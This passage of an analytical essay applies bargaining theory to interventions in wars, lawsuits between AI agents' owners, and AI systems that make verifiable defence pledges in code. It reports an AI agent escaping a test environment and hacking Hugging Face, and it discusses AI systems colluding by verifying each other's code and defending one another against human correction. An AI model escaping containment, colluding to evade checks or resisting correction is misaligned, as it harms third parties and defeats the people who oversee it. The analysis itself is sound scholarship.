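|---|---|---|
| Each opposing pair | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Each opposing pair of rivals | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Each opposing pair of non-rivals | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Help for one side only | 0.86 (not statistically significant) | 0.93 (not statistically significant) |

If a war would otherwise last five years on average and its chance of ending stays constant, two outside interveners backing opposite sides would extend it to about 5.6 years if they are not rivals and about seven if they are. Han and Keskin suggest that rivals prolong wars more because they distrust each other's promises and have more reason to hide how much help they give. But the estimate for rivals is imprecise, so the true gap between rivals and non-rivals could be much smaller.

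The effect cannot keep growing at this rate as more states join. In 2014, 50 states supported the Afghan government and four supported the Taliban, which makes 200 opposing pairs. Taken literally, the estimate for all pairs implies that the war had almost no chance of ending, yet it ended in 2021. The results are more believable for wars with only a few pairs, which make up most of the data.

Most of this research measures the help disputants received rather than the help they expected, and the two can have different effects. Rebels may keep fighting for years in the hope of outside support that never comes, but a data set that records only actual support would count their war as one without intervention.

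### A war of attrition with a third player

In a war of attrition, both sides suffer losses until one gives up and is defeated. Suppose the government can hold out for six years and the rebels for four, but neither knows the other's limit. The table shows how different kinds of help would change the war if both sides fought to their limits.

| Outside help | Rebels' limit | Government's limit | Length of war | Winner |
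|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 6 years | 4 years | Government |
| Some money for the rebels | 5 years | 6 years | 5 years | Government |
| More money for the rebels | 8 years | 6 years | 6 years | Rebels |
| Air strikes on the rebels | 2 years | 6 years | 2 years | Government |
| Money for the government | 4 years | 9 years | 4 years | Government |

Money prolongs the war when it goes to the side that would have given up first. Money for the stronger side can shorten the war if the weaker side learns of it and gives up early. Air strikes shorten the war by increasing the rebels' losses each year. The average effect of intervention therefore depends on which side outsiders help, how they help and what the other side knows.

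In *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition*, Powell (2017) models an outside power that chooses whether and when to take sides. It cares which side wins, and if it takes sides, it also wants to have backed the winner. It may profit from the war, perhaps through arms sales, or be harmed by it, perhaps because refugees cross its border. If it profits, it has less reason to end the fighting.

Powell identifies a "boomerang" effect that tends to make the outside power's choice hard to predict and coalitions unstable. Expected support for one side could push an outsider towards the other. Suppose, for example, that each side is equally likely to be tough (able to fight for many years) or weak, and that everyone expects the outsider to join the government. As a result, 80% of weak rebel groups give up in the first year, but only 10% of weak governments do.

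If both sides are still fighting a year later, there is an 83% chance that the rebels are tough and only a 53% chance that the government is. The rebels now look more likely to win, so an outsider that wants to back the winner has a reason to join them. But if everyone had expected it to join the rebels, weak governments would have been the ones to give up early, and a government still fighting would look like the better partner. Neither expectation is stable, so the disputants may have no reliable way to estimate r even if they know exactly what the outsider wants.

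Powell also warns against simple comparisons between wars with and without intervention. How a war is going influences both whether an outside power joins and when the war ends.

### Whether outsiders choose long wars

Suppose there are 100 easy wars that last two years and 100 hard ones that last ten, and that outside help has no effect on their length. If outsiders join 10 of the easy wars and 60 of the hard ones, the wars they join last 8.9 years on average and the others last 4.5. Intervention would appear to roughly double the length of a war, but the difference arises only because outsiders join more of the hard wars.

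Han and Keskin deal with part of this problem by recording foreign support year by year. A long war has more time to attract supporters, so counting all the support it received would exaggerate the effect. They also control for income, population, mountainous terrain and whether the war is over territory. Their results are similar when they leave out wars that lasted ten years or more.

The estimated association between opposing interveners and long wars is the same to two decimal places after adjusting for unmeasured differences in how prone countries are to long wars. This is reassuring, but it may only mean that there was little to adjust for. A foreign government may still know that a particular rebel group is well organised and likely to fight for years, and no control variable records that judgement. The association is well established, but the causal effect is probably smaller than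 the published hazard ratios imply.

### Who wins

Studies have often found that foreign help makes rebels more likely to win but does little to help governments win. Stephen Gent argued in 2008 that this difference comes partly from when outsiders intervene. They want their help to matter, so they tend to join when the rebels are strong, whichever side they support.

For example, suppose a government beats weak rebels 90% of the time and strong rebels 50% of the time. Suppose also that outsiders intervene only when the rebels are strong, and that their help raises the chance of victory for the side they support by 20 percentage points.

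| | Government wins | Rebels win |
|---|---|---|
| Weak rebels, no help for either side | 90% | 10% |
| Strong rebels, help for the government | 70% | 30% |
| Strong rebels, help for the rebels | 30% | 70% |

If outsiders join every war with strong rebels, the only wars left for comparison are those with weak rebels. Governments with foreign help would then win less often than those without it, so the help would look harmful. Rebels with foreign help would win 60 percentage points more often than those without it, which is three times the true effect.

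Patricia Sullivan and Johannes Karreth found in 2015 that military intervention on a government's side improved the government's chances only when the rebels could fight at least as well as the state. Most governments already have the stronger conventional army. They fail to defeat guerrillas because they cannot find the fighters or win over the people who shelter them, and foreign troops may not solve either problem. Foreign help improved rebels' chances more generally, because rebels usually lack the heavy weapons and trained soldiers that an intervening state can provide.

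Even if foreign support for a government is certain, it should do little to deter guerrillas who do not plan to fight the government's army in the open. A rebel group with a foreign patron has more reason to demand better terms before a war.

### Rebels and states with treaties

These findings may not apply to states with defence pacts. A pact sets out in advance who has promised to help and under what conditions, while the KLA had to infer its chances from speeches, earlier interventions and private hints from diplomats. A treaty can also exclude wars that the target provokes. Such an exclusion is harder to maintain in humanitarian intervention, because outsiders who want to stop a massacre may feel obliged to act even if the rebels deliberately provoked it.

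Civil wars also differ from wars between states in how they are settled. Rebels often have to give up their weapons to make peace with a government that could later attack them, so a foreign patron may be their only protection against a broken promise. Two states can usually settle a border dispute and keep their armies. Foreign help may therefore prolong a civil war in ways that do not apply to most wars between states. Data on how long wars last also leave out pacts that deterred an attack, because no war took place.

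Bosnia's leaders thought that outside help depended on whether they were seen as a state or a rebel group. They delayed independence in 1991, when Serb forces were still busy fighting in Croatia, because foreign governments were not yet ready to recognise a new state. Izetbegovic later said he had expected those governments to defend a state they had recognised. But recognition did not oblige any of them to fight, and Bosnia had no defence pact that did.

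## Governments and courts as expected interveners between AI agents

Bosnia's leaders had to guess whether any foreign government would fight for them. Two companies whose AI agents are in a dispute can be more certain of outside intervention, because either company can sue and a court will then usually have to decide the case. They will find it harder to predict what the court will decide, how long it will take and who will have to pay.

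### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

Mnookin and Kornhauser's study of divorce, *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (1979), is the best-known account of how people negotiate when they expect a court to step in. They argued that divorce law mainly serves to give couples a framework for reaching their own agreements. Couples probably contested fewer than 10% of American divorces in court, but spouses who know what a judge would order have no reason to accept anything worse in a settlement. They call these expected court outcomes "bargaining endowments".

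In one example, a couple owns $10,000 of shares that a court would divide equally, and going to court would cost each spouse $1,000. Each would end up with $4,000, so neither will settle for less. If the husband threatens to sue unless he gets $5,500, his wife can usually call his bluff, because suing would leave him with only $4,000.

AI agents could bargain in the same way. Suppose a buyer's agent pays a seller's agent 100 for a dataset that turns out to be useless, and demands a refund. Both owners think the buyer has a 60% chance of winning back the full 100 in court, so the expected award is 60. Each side would spend 15 on the case. Suing is therefore worth 45 to the buyer and would cost the seller 75, so both prefer any refund between 45 and 75 to a lawsuit.

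This is the bargaining range from the war model, with the expected award replacing the challenger's chance of winning and legal fees replacing the costs of war. A change in the law that reduced the expected award would shift the range in the same way that a lower chance of winning does in the war model.

*Bargaining in the shadow of the law* (Cooter, Marks and Mnookin, 1982) likewise treats a trial as a breakdown in bargaining. Mnookin and Kornhauser's reasons for such breakdowns include bluffing, overconfidence and disputes over things the parties cannot divide, all of which have counterparts in Fearon's work on war. They also list spite, since some spouses will pay to hurt each other. Hammond and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to reduce tendencies such as vengefulness in AI agents by changing how the agents are trained.

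*The Elusive Shadow of the Law* calls it an open question how closely real negotiators follow the law. Drawing on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced people, it proposes that the law's influence depends partly on how people frame their claims and where they get their information. An AI agent can look up case law in seconds, so it may estimate a likely award better than most divorcing couples can. But framing could still matter, since prompt wording strongly affected how language models behaved in the simulated dispute over Greenland.

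### How a court differs from an ally

An ally usually helps the target, whereas a court applies rules and may find for either side. The prospect of a court case therefore strengthens whichever disputant has the better legal claim, even if that is the challenger.

A court can also hold both disputants to a settlement, as a sheriff could have done for Fearon's gunslingers. Two companies can write their settlement into a contract, and if one breaks it, the other can sue. Courts can therefore solve some commitment problems, while an ally mainly changes the odds of a fight. But a judgment does little against a company whose assets the court cannot seize.

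Regulators can act even if neither disputant asks them to, and even after the disputants have settled. Suppose a regulator would fine the seller 20, but only if the dispute reached court. The seller would pay up to 95 to settle, which would widen the settlement range from 45–75 to 45–95. If the regulator would impose the fine even if they settled, the range would stay at 45–75. The fine could still discourage the seller from selling useless data.

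Courts and regulators often act only after harm has occurred. A judge can order a company to stop doing something, but usually only after someone notices the danger and asks for an order. Money awarded afterward can make up for a lost payment, but it cannot make leaked information secret again.

### Fast agents and slow courts

An agent can take a payment in seconds, while a lawsuit over it may last for months. Suppose that during the case the buyer loses 20 from not having the money, and the seller gains 20 by using it. The buyer would now accept a refund of 25, and the seller would pay at most 55. Delay favours whoever holds the disputed asset, so agents have a reason to take it first and negotiate afterwards, as states sometimes do with territory. Courts can offset this by adding enough interest to the award.

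Some losses are too small to sue over. With a 60% chance of winning and legal costs of 15, the buyer would not go to court over a loss of less than 25. An agent that cheated 10,000 buyers out of 20 each could keep 200,000, and no single buyer would have a reason to sue. A regulator or a group lawsuit could combine the claims.

Slow courts also encourage disputants to enforce agreements themselves. Mnookin and Kornhauser describe divorced mothers who restrict a father's visits when he stops paying child support. The law generally does not allow this, but restricting visits can be faster, cheaper and more effective than going to court. For the same reason, a father may prefer monthly payments to a lump sum, because he can stop paying if the mother blocks his visits. Schelling had already made the general point that dividing a large promise into small ones keeps either side from ever having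 much at risk.

AI agents could take this approach much further. A buyer's agent could pay for the data in 100 instalments, checking each piece before paying for the next, so that cheating would never cost it more than 1. But this works only for things the agents can exchange in pieces, and it doesn't protect outsiders whom their actions harm. Another AI system might be able to step in quickly enough to prevent such harm, if the agents believed it would.

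### Unclear liability and rival governments

A victim may not know whom to sue. Hammond and colleagues explain that legal liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended the harm or should have expected it, perhaps nobody is liable. There is little case law on what developers and users should expect. If several agents contributed to the harm, a court also has to divide the responsibility among their owners.

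This uncertainty can prevent a settlement even when everyone agrees that the victim will win. Suppose an agent causes a loss of 100, and a court is certain to make either its developer or its user pay. The victim would spend 20 on suing both, so it wants at least 80. The developer and the user each think they have only a 20% chance of having to pay, and each would spend 15 on lawyers, so each offers at most 35. Together they offer at most 70, so the case goes to court. If the law clearly made the user liable, the victim would spend only 15 on suing the user alone and would accept as little as 85. The user would pay up to 115, so the two could settle.

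A similar problem arises when the owners live in different countries and each expects its own government or courts to take its side. In the refund dispute, suppose the buyer expects its country's court to award it 80, while the seller expects its own country's court to award the buyer only 40. The buyer wants at least 65 and the seller will pay at most 55, so no settlement is better for both than a lawsuit. Both may be right about their own courts and disagree only about which one will decide.

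The owners could avoid this by choosing a court in their contract before any dispute. The range would be 65–95 if they chose the buyer's court and 25–55 if they chose the seller's. The victim of a cyberattack does not have this option because it has no contract with the attacker.

### Recent lawsuits and investigations

Recent cases give owners some idea of what to expect from courts and regulators. They are all disputes over what companies' agents did, and none shows agents bargaining while expecting a court to intervene.

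Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity on 4 November 2025, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). The dispute concerns an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that can shop on Amazon for its users. In March 2026 a court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order on 4 August. According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), the judges treated the assistant as a tool and held that, under American hacking law, the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers.

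The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The main dispute was still undecided more than ten months after Amazon sued.

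A company that judged Amazon's chances by the March order would have been badly wrong by August. In Mnookin and Kornhauser's terms, the August ruling reduced Amazon's bargaining endowment against companies with similar shopping agents, although Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service. Amazon has also acted without waiting for a court. After Meta refused to remove Amazon from its assistant, Muse, Amazon began blocking Muse the day before it filed the new complaint.

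On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agent had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in led California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to sue OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

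The lawsuit is weeks old and its allegations are unproven. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Foreseeability matters because a developer may escape liability for harm it had no reason to expect. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If this is true, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the attack was a surprise.

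The European Commission has moved more slowly. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents during testing.

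The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU, as one would expect of a government protecting its own companies. But an owner's home government may not take its side. California sued OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco.

### Identifying agents and assigning liability

Hammond and colleagues discuss several ways to make AI agents easier to govern. Agent IDs would make agents easier to monitor and could help them trust one another. With clearer liability rules, owners would know who has to pay.

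IDs and clearer rules work best together. Suppose the seller's agent intends to cheat the buyer out of 100. The buyer can identify the seller half the time, and a court would then hold the seller liable 60% of the time. Ignoring legal costs, the seller expects to repay 30 and keep 70. The table shows how the two measures would change this.

| | Seller identified | Seller held liable if identified | Expected repayment | Award that would make cheating unprofitable |
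|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 50% | 60% | 30 | More than 333 |
| Agent IDs | 90% | 60% | 54 | More than 185 |
| Clear liability rule | 50% | 90% | 45 | More than 222 |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 81 | More than 123 |

Even with both measures, the seller gains 19 on average if the court only orders it to return the money. The court would have to add a penalty, but it could be much smaller than without the measures.

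Hammond and colleagues suggest that existing rules on joint and several liability could help when several agents cause harm together. Under these rules, the victim can recover the whole loss from any one of the liable owners, and the owners can then argue among themselves about how to share it. The rules do not help if the law has not settled whether anyone is liable.

Another proposal is to build tools that undo an agent's actions, which could prevent a dispute from escalating. These tools could work as quickly as the agents do, but they could not reverse every kind of harm.

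Agent IDs would be least effective against people who intend to cause harm, because those people have the most reason to run agents without IDs. Open-source agents are especially hard to control after release. Companies may also invest too little in tools for monitoring and reporting incidents, and Hammond and colleagues think this may justify government support. Developers, users and computers are spread across many countries, so national rules would leave gaps unless governments coordinated them.

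### Legal rights for AI systems

These proposals assume that an agent acts for an owner who can sue and be sued. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, considers AI systems that pursue their own goals. It argues that people and such systems would each have a reason to disempower the other first, even though both would do better in peace. It proposes letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. Many small, mutually beneficial trades would then give both sides more to gain from peace than from conflict.

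In the bargaining model, these rights address a commitment problem. Suppose a company promises an AI system 40 units of computing time for a piece of work. Once the work is done, the company gains by withholding the computing time, so a system that cannot sue has little reason to trust the promise. A court that would enforce the contract makes the promise believable. Property also gives the system something to lose if it breaks its own promises.

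The proposal to let AI systems make contracts and go to court is weakest for the most dangerous systems. A court can restrain an AI system only while governments have the power to enforce the court's judgments, and a system that expects to become much stronger may keep its contracts only until it does. Governments could also withdraw these rights later, and a system that foresaw this would have less reason to rely on them. The proposal adds little for agents that simply serve their owners, because the owners can already make contracts and go to court.

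According to Catholic World News, Pope Leo XIV raised another objection on 30 October 2026, when he warned AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. A company could, for example, make an agent with assets of 10 legally responsible for its own actions. If the agent then caused a loss of 100, the victim could recover at most 10, and the company would have little reason to prevent the harm.

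The law could let an AI system make contracts and own property and still make the company behind it pay for any harm the system could not cover. This would protect victims, but the company might still argue in court that the system had acted on its own, which is the confusion about responsibility that the Pope warned against.

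## Verifiable promises by AI systems to defend others

A court usually acts only after someone has broken a contract. An AI system that promises to defend someone might be able to prove in advance that it will keep its word, by letting both disputants inspect the program that will make the decision. If they can confirm that the program will join the fight, r is 1 for both of them. They don't have to interpret costly signals or vague statements, as governments do, and they have no reason to disagree about r.

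*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies Fearon's explanations for war to conflict between powerful AI systems. Clifton expects that such systems may be able to inspect one another and bind themselves in ways that people cannot. The underlying theory is older, and most of it concerns two players and no outside power.

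### Programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed the game by having each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. Suppose both submit this one:

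```
if other_program == my_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The two programs are identical, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If a player submits any other program, the opponent's program defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz's version for many players looks more like collective defence. Everyone submits the same program, and if one player's program differs, all the others act to keep that player's payoff as low as possible. But they respond to a change in the program's text rather than to an attack, so they would punish a player that had only renamed a variable. If two players changed their programs together, the others would punish only the lower-numbered one.

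Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Oesterheld proposed a less brittle program in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). It cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise does what the other program would do against it. If that probability is 5%, two such programs simulate each other for about 20 steps before one simulation cooperates outright, and every earlier step then copies it. The two programs therefore always cooperate, even if their code is written differently. A program that always defects against this one gets an average payoff of only 1.2.

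Another approach is to write a program that cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program will cooperate. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of such a program cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, without needing an endless chain of proofs about proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts this theory into a form that a computer can check.

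### Commitments that depend on other commitments

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended the idea from programs to any commitment device, such as a contract or a lawyer with fixed instructions. The paper begins by warning that if two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

Two outside powers could also make promises that cannot both be kept. Suppose one publishes a program that joins a war if and only if the other joins, and the other publishes a program that joins if and only if the first stays out. Whatever they do, one of them breaks its promise. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each commitment device respond to the other device rather than to the action it produces. If the devices were price advertisements, each would have to name a price for every advertisement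 the competitor might print.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a rich enough set of devices, two players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each at least as much as it could secure on its own. In the running example with no outside power, either disputant can always fight, so devices could sustain any settlement that gives the challenger between 0.6 and 0.8. The theorem does not determine which settlement they reach. Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. The buyer and seller would have to talk first to agree on which contract to sign.

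Devices could also make Powell's idea of drawing lots for an indivisible prize work. Without them it fails, because the loser can refuse to hand over the prize. In the proof by Kalai and colleagues, each player submits a random number and the two numbers together determine the result, so neither player can rig the draw. The devices then carry out the result.

### Revealing strength without exposing a weakness

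These results assume that neither side has private information. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) drops that assumption. Its example is a war that happens because a strong state would lose too much by proving its strength.

Suppose the challenger wins with probability 0.7 against a weak target and 0.4 against a strong one, and thinks there is a 25% chance that the target is strong. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Demanding 0.8, which only a weak target would accept, gives the challenger 0.675 on average. This is more than the 0.5 it would get from a demand of 0.5, which either type would accept, so the challenger demands 0.8 and a strong target fights.

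The strong target could invite inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, and an attack on that point would lower its payoff by another 0.1. After an inspection, the challenger would offer the target only 0.5, which is what the target expects from war anyway, so it keeps the inspectors out.

The target can solve this with a conditional program that reveals everything, but only to a challenger whose program will then settle for 0.45 and leave the weak point alone. The strong target gets 0.55 instead of 0.5, and the challenger gets 0.45 instead of the 0.3 it expects from fighting a strong opponent. If the target could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, it would not need the conditional program.

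An outside power may likewise have to reveal where its weapons or computers are to prove that it can keep a pledge. Conditional disclosure would let it reveal these locations only to disputants whose programs could not use the information against it. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that a player can withhold information but cannot fake it. They describe their results as an upper bound on cooperation because current systems lack the abilities the model assumes.

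### A defence pledge in code

In the running example, where the disputants each hold half the prize, the range of settlements moves to 0.3–0.5 if the target is certain to receive help, so the challenger does not attack.

However, the target can now press for more. The challenger would accept anything above 0.3 to avoid fighting two opponents, so the target could demand up to 0.7. If the demand led to war, the target would still expect the 0.5 it already has. The target therefore risks nothing by asking, which is a simple case of moral hazard.

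The outside power can remove the temptation by publishing a pledge that lapses if the target asks for more than its present share:

```
if challenger_attacked_first and target_highest_demand <= 0.5:
    defend(target)
else:
    stay_out()
```

| | Unconditional pledge | Pledge that lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger's payoff from attacking a target that asks for no more than 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Challenger's payoff from war after the target demands more | 0.3 | 0.6 |
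| Target's payoff from war after it demands more | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Most the target can keep in a settlement after it demands more | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The two pledges deter the challenger equally well. Under the second pledge, a target that demands more loses its protection and has to concede at least 0.1 of what it already holds.

Benson's conditional commitments have the same structure as an AI system's promise to defend a target, but a government can reconsider once war starts. If the outside power cannot switch the AI system off, it can make a believable promise even when it is reluctant to fight. The challenger then leaves the target alone, and the outside power never has to fight.

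### What the pledge depends on

The pledge can be imperfect and still work, because the challenger prefers keeping 0.5 to fighting as long as it thinks help is more than one third likely. But help depends on several conditions all holding, so their probabilities multiply. If there is an 80% chance that the published program is the one running, a 70% chance that it will identify the attacker correctly and a 60% chance that it will have the resources to fight, help is only about 34% likely.

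Clifton illustrates the first doubt with two robots that make their choices by pressing buttons. Reading a robot's source code shows what the code will output, but not that the robot will press the matching button. Clifton suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact without revealing anything else, may help to close this "credibility gap". A pledge by a modern AI system is also hard to verify because a neural network would probably have to decide what counts as an attack, and nobody can read a network's weights the way they can read the four lines above.

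Identifying the attacker is hard for people too, and an AI agent can route a break-in through someone else's computers. The program could also mistakenly defend a target that demands too much, and if it would do so more than a third of the time, the challenger would again have reason to make concessions.

A program's text also does not show whether its owner has promised the same resources to several targets. Suppose an outside power can fight only one war but has pledged to defend four targets from four different challengers. A challenger that attacks alone faces certain intervention and expects 0.3, less than the 0.5 it already holds, so the pledges deter it. If all four attack together and the program picks one war at random, each faces only a 25% chance of intervention and expects 0.525, so the pledges no longer deter them.

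The condition that restrains the target also gives the challenger a new way to cheat. If the challenger can forge a message in which the target demands 0.6, the pledge lapses and the target loses its defender. If the challenger had to attack before learning whether the forgery had worked, it would gain from attacking only if forgeries worked more than two thirds of the time. But if the outside power announces when the pledge has lapsed, the challenger can wait for the announcement and risk nothing. It can also test forgeries on its own copy of the published program until one works.

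To guard against forged messages, the pledge could require the target's digital signature on any demand and lapse only if the target repeated the demand after a warning. It would still have the same weakness as other automatic responses, because a challenger could see which small seizures would not trigger it.

### Pledges that collide

Code that makes a promise believable can do the same for a threat. A challenger could publish a program that attacks unless it receives 0.75. Clifton points out that the law does not usually let people arrange to be jailed for not carrying out a threat, and asks how much would change if anyone could commit to anything.

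*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents which care only about consequences will want to commit before they have thought carefully, because whoever commits first can force the others to adapt. This is usually compared to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

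Suppose two disputants, with no outside power involved, would normally settle on 0.7 for the challenger. The challenger can commit to fight unless it gets at least 0.75, and the target can commit to concede no more than 0.65. Either commitment works if the other side stays flexible. If both commit without seeing the other's program, they fight, even though many settlements would have been better for both.

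| | Target stays flexible | Target commits |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger stays flexible | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.65 / 0.35 |
| Challenger commits | 0.75 / 0.25 | War: 0.60 / 0.20 |

In the equilibrium where neither side knows what the other will do, each commits half the time, so war breaks out 25% of the time. The challenger gets 0.675 on average and the target gets 0.275.

As a remedy, Clifton proposes a more careful commitment to fight only if the other side refuses a particular split. Any split that gives the challenger between 0.675 and 0.725 is better for both sides than the race. Clifton accepts that this commitment fails if the two sides calculate different splits. Kokotajlo describes a disaster of this kind, in which two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies but end up at war because they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying.

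One reader of Kokotajlo's post replied that sensible agents can make racing to commit pointless. If the target thinks 0.7 is a fair share for the challenger, and the challenger has committed to demanding 0.75, the target can accept with a probability slightly below 14/15. The challenger then gets slightly less than 0.7 on average, so it gains nothing by committing. This is a good answer when both sides agree on what is fair, but when they disagree, each may treat the other's honest demand as an attempt to cheat.

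Greater transparency could help or hurt. Clifton notes that close observation makes it hard for a country to build a doomsday device in secret, but also gives a driver in a game of chicken more reason to throw out the steering wheel, because the other driver can see it happen.

Defence pledges can collide, as threats can. Suppose one outside power pledges to defend the target and another pledges to defend the challenger, each against whoever attacks first. The first power's program counts a cyberattack as an attack, but the second's counts only physical force. If the challenger hacks the target, the first power strikes the challenger, and the second power's program treats that strike as the first attack. The hack then leads to a war between four parties, even though both programs work as written. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the related practical concern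 that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code and may lead to incompatible implementations.

### Experiments with language models

Language models can now read and write strategies of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% after they scrambled every name. Newer models may well do better, but even occasional misreadings matter for deterrence, because a challenger that wrongly concludes that a pledge is empty will attack.

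Copies of another model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs to play against each other, revising them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. Copies told to use deception did not do much better than their opponents. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and later relied more on how the opponent had behaved. In a simulation where successful types spread, both cooperative and deceptive types could persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximised their own score took over.

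*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses strategies written in ordinary English. One player either splits a sum equally or takes all of it, and a language model determines which by applying that player's strategy to the other's. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all 81 pairings of nine strategies, and two other models each agreed with at least 78 of its decisions.

A strategy that Glass calls Chivalry comes closest to defending a third party. It treats each opponent as that opponent would treat someone who always shares, so it won't share with a player that exploits generous players. With the payoffs Glass used, one player using Chivalry is enough to make exploiting up to five generous players unprofitable.

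Another strategy, Cooperation coalition, also punishes exploiters, but it takes from generous players too, because their generosity helps exploiters survive. Chivalry punishes it for this, and it punishes Chivalry in return. Both strategies share with cooperators and oppose exploitation, but they fight over how to treat generous players. Glass simulated selection from 2,000 random starting mixtures. In about 80% of them, Cooperation coalition prevailed and the generous players disappeared, while in the rest Chivalry prevailed and the generous players survived. This small, artificial example shows how incompatible pledges can set well-meaning defenders against each other.

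In experiments with simple programs, Duclaux and colleagues found that letting players know more about each other increased cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They see this as a possible danger, because many safety methods rely on AI systems checking one another, and systems that can verify each other's promises may collude more easily. A pledge to defend another AI system could also include defending it against people trying to correct it.

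No published experiment appears to include a third player that can intervene in a dispute to defend one side. Even Chivalry only withholds its own share from an exploiter when the two meet. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest adding more players to their games, but their example is two agents joining forces to beat a third. Testing a defence pledge would require a third agent whose program both disputants can read before the challenger decides whether to attack.
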